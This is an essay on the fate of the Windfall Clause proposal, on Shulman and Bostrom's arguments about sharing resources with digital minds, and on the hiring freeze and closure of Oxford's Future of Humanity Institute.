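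Larks (2023), in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, expected rival companies to strongly dislike the causes the winner would fund. If managers choose where the money goes, a chief executive who owns a tenth of the company might give up a 10% share of the profits in return for 5% plus control over the half that goes to charity. Many technology executives have strong and opposing political views, so they would fear losing to a rival who could then spend trillions on the other side, and the race could get worse. One commenter answered that the distribution plans sketched in the report all used a trust outside the company's control. Larks's main remedy was to fix the beneficiaries in advance. This seems right, and it would also strengthen the case that Bova and colleagues made.

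### What happened instead

No AI company appears to have adopted a Windfall Clause. Larks wrote in the discussion of the 2023 post that no company they knew of had set up a legally binding trust for this purpose.

Before the FHI report appeared, OpenAI had come closest to adopting a windfall clause. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any excess going to the non-profit that controlled the company. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares and gave the non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, about 26% of the company. The foundation can benefit long before any windfall arrives, but it gave up the feature that resembled the clause, its claim to all returns above the cap.

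Another advance agreement proved just as easy to change. Some terms of OpenAI's contract with Microsoft depended on whether OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans at most work. In February 2026 the two companies said that the contract's definition of AGI was unchanged. In April they announced that OpenAI's payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) read as the end of the AGI clause. Two parties can always rewrite a contract if both agree, so a Windfall Clause would need an independent beneficiary with the power to refuse changes.

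By 2026 the discussion had moved from voluntary promises about distant profits to public ownership. OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" in April, according to Tom's Hardware. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, described a plan by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for each leading AI company to give up 5% of its equity. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted them to give up 50%. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, valued that larger stake at $7 trillion and argued that AI companies are a poor fit for wealth funds, which usually invest income from resources such as oil. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested that taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains could fund a universal basic income.

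In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suspected that the companies wanted insurance against regulation, among other things. O'Keefe and colleagues had openly listed protection from governments as a reason to sign, so a selfish motive needn't count against such an offer. The larger change is that an American fund would mostly benefit Americans. The FHI team had wanted to share a windfall with the whole world, partly because taxes mostly help the citizens of the country that collects them.

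### Minds that could get more out of everything

O'Keefe and colleagues took for granted that only humans would share the windfall. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) also considered digital minds, which run on computers and may be AI systems or brain emulations. They assumed that a suitably built digital mind could be conscious and could have moral status, meaning that its interests would count for their own sake.

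Aaron Gertler (2020) shared draft 1.1 of the paper on an effective altruism forum on 1 December 2020, and Shulman and Bostrom (2021) published the final version in the collection *Rethinking Moral Status*. The first draft was about "utility monsters", the philosopher Robert Nozick's name for imaginary beings that gain so much from every sacrifice that utilitarianism seems to demand we give them everything. Shulman and Bostrom later dropped the term because it could be offensive and introduced two others.

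A *super-beneficiary* is far better than any human at turning resources into wellbeing. A *super-patient* has higher moral status than a human, so its pain would matter more than equally bad human pain. Some philosophers deny that anything could have higher moral status than a human. Shelly Kagan thinks it is possible, because the mental capacities that give humans their status come in degrees. Shulman and Bostrom concentrated on super-beneficiaries, which required them to assume only that a digital mind could have the same moral status as a human.

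They described nine ways in which digital minds could have an advantage over humans. One is that software is easy to copy, so a digital population could grow as much in a few years as a human one does in centuries. Each mind might also need little energy. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Computer hardware also switches millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might have thousands of years of experience in one calendar year.

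Digital minds could also have an advantage in pleasure. Designers could leave out the hunger, boredom and habit that limit human enjoyment, and they might create pleasures more intense than any that humans can feel. An animal that stays in a fire can lose all its chances of reproducing within moments, whereas no single meal matters nearly as much. Natural selection therefore favored extreme pain more strongly than extreme pleasure, but designers would not have to copy that imbalance.

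On theories that equate wellbeing with getting what one wants, a designer could create minds whose wishes are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. The designer could also give minds very strong desires, though it's hard to compare the strength of desires between two minds. On theories that value knowledge, friendship and achievement, digital minds could have superhuman amounts of each. Finally, human-sized minds may be inefficient, since it would be a coincidence if the ideal size were ours. If wellbeing rises more slowly than the resources required as minds get bigger, many tiny minds would be best, and if it rises faster, a few giant ones would.

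This list is broad enough that the conclusion is hard to avoid by switching to a different theory of wellbeing. But all nine routes depend on digital minds having interests that matter morally.

David Mathers (2022), in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, noticed that the paper conflates two claims. It defines a super-beneficiary as an individual, but the first route, fast copying, produces a crowd whose members may each be quite ordinary. The difference matters to anyone who denies that many small claims can add up to outweigh one large claim. Such a person could reject the crowd's combined claim but would still have to address the claim of a single mind with enormous needs or capacities.

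### How small a share could humans accept?

A strict utilitarian would give super-beneficiaries everything and let humanity die out once it was no longer useful. Most people reject that, but Shulman and Bostrom showed that ordinary commitments to equality can also harm humans. Suppose a fund pays every person $1,000 a month. If digital minds later outnumber humans by 99 to 1 and have an equal right to the money, each payment falls to $10. That might be plenty for a program, but a human would starve on it. With equal votes, the digital majority would also control the laws on tax and property.

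The authors compared three ways to divide the world's resources.

| Humans' share | Super-beneficiaries' share | For a utilitarian | For an ordinary human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | far below the best | the best outcome |
| 0% | 100% | the best outcome | disastrous |
| 0.01% | 99.99% | about 99.99% as good as the best | perhaps 90% as good as the best, or better |

The last division depends on the authors' expectation that digital minds would make the world astronomically richer. If total wealth grew a millionfold, 0.01% of it would be a hundred times humanity's current wealth, and people might not gain much more from the rest. If wealth grew only tenfold, the same share would be a thousandth of what humanity has now, so the argument for this division applies only to a very rich future.

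In that future, people with different moral views could all prefer the compromise to gambling on getting everything. The compromise also protects against moral error, since someone sure that only human welfare matters, or only total welfare, might be wrong.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar had argued in 2010 that humans have reason not to create beings with stronger claims than their own. One possible defense is that morality concerns making people happy rather than creating happy people, so nobody has a duty to create super-beneficiaries. Shulman and Bostrom answered that a strict version of this view would also give us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. They accepted that a weaker version, which gives extra weight to people already alive, might have wider appeal. It would fit their compromise fairly well.

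Humans might instead claim the right to favour their own kind, as states favour their citizens. The authors warned that people once defended racial oppression in similar terms. They proposed that two beings with the same functions and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. Equal status need not mean identical rules. If people could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste, governments would surely limit births, and they could apply the same limits to minds that copy themselves.

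The hardest problem is making the bargain last once digital minds are more numerous and capable than humans. Shulman and Bostrom suggested creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to protect humanity's share. Philosophers such as Jürgen Habermas and Michael Sandel have objected to designing children's characters, and the same worry applies here. Shulman and Bostrom replied that a programmer has to give a digital mind some set of preferences, so there is no natural default to respect. This is true, but it doesn't show that makers may choose the preferences that suit themselves, and breeding a servant to love serving would raise the same doubt.

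### From thought experiment to company policy

Shulman and Bostrom developed their practical proposals in a follow-up, *Propositions concerning digital minds and society*. One critic, in *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"*, found the list too conservative and too human-centred, and thought it seemed to assume that rights written for people would survive in a world of superintelligent machines. A later research agenda, *Digital Minds*, took up Shulman and Bostrom's point about copying and warned of a possible population explosion. It added that the designs that produce consciousness may have little commercial value, in which case companies might have no reason to build such minds in large numbers.

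AI companies now disagree publicly about AI welfare. In August 2025, Anthropic gave some of its Claude models the ability to end a conversation with a persistently abusive user. The company said the feature was only for extreme cases and that it remained highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, argued in an essay the same month that there was no evidence that existing AI systems are conscious. He also called work on their welfare dangerous because it could lead people to campaign for AI rights.

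Shulman and Bostrom also warned that giving digital minds equal claims might leave humans with almost nothing, but they wanted to prevent that with a settlement that served both humans and digital minds. Anthropic's feature is a much smaller step. It takes almost nothing from users, and nobody has yet had to decide whether a digital mind should receive money, votes or electricity that a human also wants.

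## When did the freeze begin, who imposed it, and why?

The freeze most likely began in the last months of 2020, probably before a draft of Shulman and Bostrom's paper circulated that December. Former staff say the Faculty imposed it. The Faculty has not published its reasons, and almost all the evidence about them comes from people who worked at FHI, who disagree about how much FHI itself was to blame.

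### The start date

In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) said that the Faculty imposed a freeze on fundraising and hiring "starting in 2020". Sandberg uses almost the same sentence in his history, so the two count as one account. Ough, who interviewed many former staff, dates the hiring freeze to late 2020. The freeze stopped FHI from taking on new staff or research scholars.

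Some accounts date the freeze to 2021. One former employee recalled that the Research Scholars Programme tried and failed to recruit a new group in January 2021, but elsewhere dated the freeze to later that year. The discrepancy is probably because the employee was offered a job in late 2020 but started in October 2021, so new colleagues could still have been arriving long after the Faculty stopped approving posts. Exceptions also make the freeze harder to date. Ough reports that FHI sometimes negotiated a brief easing, and Sandberg writes of "hiring freezes" in the plural.

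Relations were already bad before the freeze. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" on FHI in 2019 or 2020, when new rules and procedures were accumulating. In 2019 the staff had listed threats to the institute's survival in a shared document and voted on them. One participant recalled that many people had suggested administrative trouble, including "the hiring freeze". Unless the participant added that phrase in hindsight, some staff anticipated the freeze, although Ough writes that it shocked FHI.

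Ough says "the university" imposed the freeze, while Sandberg says the Faculty did. They can both be right, since the Faculty is part of the university and FHI hired through it. FHI's staff seem to have seen the Faculty as the obstacle, because they asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, which was badly received, and later discussed moving to the Faculty of Physics. It is unknown whether anyone above the Faculty ordered or approved the freeze.

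### Oxford's pandemic freeze

Oxford also had a university-wide recruitment freeze, which is easy to confuse with FHI's. It began on 21 April 2020, for an initial 12 months. BBC News reported in *Coronavirus* (2020) that the vice-chancellor, Louise Richardson, presented it as a response to the pandemic's financial uncertainty.

The university's recruitment freeze is a poor explanation for FHI's troubles, because it was meant to save the university's own money. The University of Oxford's *Recruitment freeze and Redeployment Protocol* (2020) exempted posts in grades 1 to 10 if external grants paid the whole cost, which would have covered many FHI researchers. The decision on such research posts stayed with the department, which in FHI's case was the Faculty. The university asked departments only to check more carefully that these grants did not add to their own costs.

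Administrative posts were less clearly exempt. The protocol's opening paragraphs exempt all externally funded posts in those grades, but its summary table exempts only research posts. Anyone who followed the table needed a central panel's approval to create an administrative post or extend an administrator's fixed-term contract, even if a donor was paying. The pandemic freeze may therefore have made it harder for FHI to hire administrators. But it didn't cover fundraising, and it can't explain a block on donor-funded research scholars.

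### Was there enough money?

Open Philanthropy, FHI's largest funder, was still generous, recommending new grants in 2020 and 2021. By January 2021 it had committed $12.3 million of its 2018 award, with the rest conditional on successful hiring, according to its *Future of Humanity Institute*.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | $939,263 | New doctoral positions |
| May 2020 | $1,586,224 | Hiring future research scholars |
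| April 2021 | $3,121,861 over two years | Programmes for early-career researchers |

Together these come to about $5.6 million. Open Philanthropy recommended the 2021 grant "via the University of Oxford" some months after the freeze apparently began, which is odd if the Faculty had banned all fundraising. The Faculty may have made an exception, or it may have banned fundraising later than hiring. A recommendation also doesn't prove that Oxford accepted the money. In any case, the former employee who recalled the failed recruitment in January wrote that the programme had still not been able to bring in new scholars.

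Some later support bypassed the university. Open Philanthropy recommended $400,000 for FHI's administrative costs through Effective Ventures, an outside charity. Good Ventures' *Effective Ventures Foundation* records a December 2022 grant of £1.5 million, made through the same charity, towards the Oxford offices that FHI shared with other groups.

FHI had donors but lacked permission to hire, and perhaps also the administrators to process hires. Sandberg gives the Faculty's "limited" capacity for hiring as one reason money went unspent. A donor can pay a researcher's whole salary without giving administrators more time to issue the contract.

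### A neighbour that could still hire

The Global Priorities Institute, founded in 2018 to study how to do the most good, went on recruiting after FHI had to stop. It belonged to the same Faculty as FHI, had offices in the same building and received money from the same main funder. Its staff also worked for the university. Its advertisement for a *Senior Research Fellow in Economics* offered a four-year contract in the Faculty of Philosophy at grade 8.

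This counts against the idea that the Faculty objected to effective altruism itself. A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism told Ough that Oxford had "a weird beef" with the movement, but the Global Priorities Institute employed William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders. The difference more likely lay in how the two institutes worked. The Global Priorities Institute wrote mainly for academic journals and held workshops and named lectures. Ough calls it less "zany" than FHI and says other academics could more easily recognise its work as research.

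Ough also noted that the Global Priorities Institute had survived the Faculty's bureaucracy, but it closed at the end of July 2025 and gave no reason in its farewell notice. Open Philanthropy had recommended another £2.4 million for it after February 2023, partly through Oxford, so it was not under the same ban on fundraising. The comparison is still evidence that the freeze was aimed at FHI, but no longer that a more conventional institute would have been safe in the long run.

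### The complaint against the Faculty

Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed that the restrictions were meant to throttle FHI. They described a clash between two ways of running a research group. Bostrom said that the Faculty was used to hiring someone to teach ancient philosophy and replacing them 40 years later, whereas he wanted to hire quickly as the important questions changed. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, thought that the Faculty cared about widely cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI cared about "cool ideas that could improve the world".

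Carrick Flynn, who worked in FHI's administration, had to read and write 308 emails to get one small grant into its account after both the funder and the university had approved it. At five minutes an email, that is more than 25 hours of work. FHI's staff began measuring bureaucracy in "Oxfords", units of 308 emails. According to a former member of Bostrom's team, FHI also lost a recruit because the Faculty moved so slowly. Sandberg adds that it was nearly impossible to hire senior people whose discipline belonged to another faculty, which was a serious handicap because FHI wanted computer scientists and biologists.

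The most serious example may be the forecasting grant. After the first wave of COVID-19, Jan Kulveit wanted to expand his team's project into medium-range forecasts for the whole world, which could have warned governments about a second wave. A philanthropic funder offered the money, but the university found it too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit planned to spend it on outside software engineers. He blamed the mismatch between how fast the crisis moved and how fast academic institutions process grants. The expansion did not go ahead, though better forecasts might not have changed what any government did.

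Unlike slow administration, a freeze requires somebody to decide on it, which is why staff suspected hostility. Several told Ough that relations had worsened after a new Faculty chair arrived in 2018. The chair declined to comment. A growing workload could equally explain the timing, because FHI received its largest grant and launched the Research Scholars Programme that same year, which would have meant more work for the Faculty whoever was in charge.

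### Faults on FHI's side

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who joined FHI in 2011 and helped run it for four years, thinks his former colleagues tell a one-sided story. He wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative", often on matters that didn't affect its intellectual independence. When he arrived, colleagues regarded the Faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant. Ó hÉigeartaigh began meeting the administrator once a month to explain what FHI wanted to do. Nearly all of it turned out to be possible, though sometimes only through a procedure that FHI had been ignoring, which had made extra work for the administrator. He was soon working overtime to help FHI meet its deadlines, and once spent Easter Monday sorting out a visa problem for a researcher's wife.

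These events happened years before the freeze, and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that relations may later have become too bad for such a remedy. Still, the events make it harder to believe that the Faculty was always impossible to work with. Flynn, who did the same kind of work for three and a half years, instead holds that Oxford killed FHI. But he also praised Ó hÉigeartaigh's careful handling of the Faculty and urged others to take his view seriously.

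The offences Ough describes were small. Staff used Gmail when they were supposed to use Outlook, and travelled without filling in risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, leaving the Faculty to pay the monthly charges. None of this would justify stopping an institute from hiring, but it could easily have used up the goodwill FHI needed when it asked for exceptions.

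Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led the Research Scholars Programme and resigned in August 2021, made a more serious criticism. In his letter to Bostrom, which he shared with staff and some allies, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but described him as a poor delegator who was reluctant to put effort into communicating with staff. He also wrote that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university, which had harmed FHI. A colleague who read a senior researcher's resignation letter that month, evidently the same one, recalled that the researcher blamed FHI's inability to hire or raise money on an "unreasonably bad relationship with the faculty".

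Cotton-Barratt had lost his programme's next intake to the freeze, so he had good reason to blame only the Faculty. He also blamed Bostrom, which makes his criticism more credible. Someone else later passed the letter to the Faculty. Bostrom thought the letter was well-meant but said it "set us back administratively by about a year". It came too late to have caused the freeze but may have prolonged it.

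Sandberg's own list of failures is similar. He writes that FHI put too little effort into university politics, badly misjudged several times how other parts of Oxford would take its messages, and kept the informal habits of a small group after it had stopped being one. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), he compared Oxford to a coral reef with crannies where unusual fish can live, and FHI to a fish that grew too big for its hole and upset its neighbours by enlarging it.

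FHI's growth may also have given the Faculty a reasonable motive. GovAI and the Research Scholars Programme brought in many junior people on short contracts, and each of them made work for an office used to hiring a few philosophers. A commenter in *FHI Future of Humanity Institute has shut down 2005 2024* had heard that this was a large part of the trouble, though another replied that it was misleading or only a small part of the story. An overloaded department might well stop a unit from expanding, but that would explain a pause in hiring better than it explains a ban on fundraising or three years of restrictions.

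The official record settles very little. When Ough sent the university detailed questions, it replied with a short statement that did not mention the freeze. It said only that the university regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI. The Faculty also reviewed FHI in early 2022, but at least one researcher who worked there never heard the outcome. On the available evidence, it is more likely that relations broke down as FHI grew, with faults on both sides, than that anyone plotted to destroy it. The Faculty's records could change that judgement.

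### What the freeze cost

FHI was unusually vulnerable to a hiring freeze because it relied on contracts of two or three years. Bostrom liked these contracts because they let him take chances on unusual people, and Sandberg estimated that FHI offered extensions to only about 30% of those it hired. Normally, new recruits replaced the people who left, but under a freeze a staff of 40 would shrink at that rate to about 12 within three years, even if nobody resigned early.

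People resigned early, and whole teams left. GovAI, by then FHI's largest team, left the university in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg says it left to escape the Faculty's restrictions. It has done well since, so its departure hurt FHI more than the field. No one replaced the research scholars, and Sandberg particularly regretted losing a "promising and diverse" group of junior researchers.

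People also left for reasons other than the freeze. The employee who started in October 2021 moved to part-time work after a few months and later resigned, citing a lack of management, support and strategy. But the freeze made permanent the losses that a healthy institute could have absorbed. By June 2022 the headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level. Tanya Singh, who ran operations and sometimes worked 22 hours a day, left that month, and the Faculty replaced her with a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours. FHI also lost the ability to update its own website that year.

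Sandberg reports that a large part of the 2018 grant was never spent, though he gives no figure.

### The closure

The freeze began before the two scandals that are sometimes blamed for FHI's end, so neither can have caused it. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had planned to give heavily to causes like FHI's, collapsed in 2022. In January 2023 Bostrom published, with an apology, an offensive email about race and intelligence that he had written in 1996. The university suspended him, then concluded in August that he was not a racist and let him return. In the discussion *FHI has shut down yesterday*, someone Oxford had consulted about FHI's future before the email row recalled that relations were "already highly dysfunctional".

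Senior staff considered appointing a chief executive, joining one of Oxford's colleges and leaving the university, but none of these happened. In late 2023 the Faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Bostrom says that the university told him it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute, and that the email had played no part. Lack of capacity would have been more convincing in 2020, when FHI was near its largest, than in 2024, when few staff remained.
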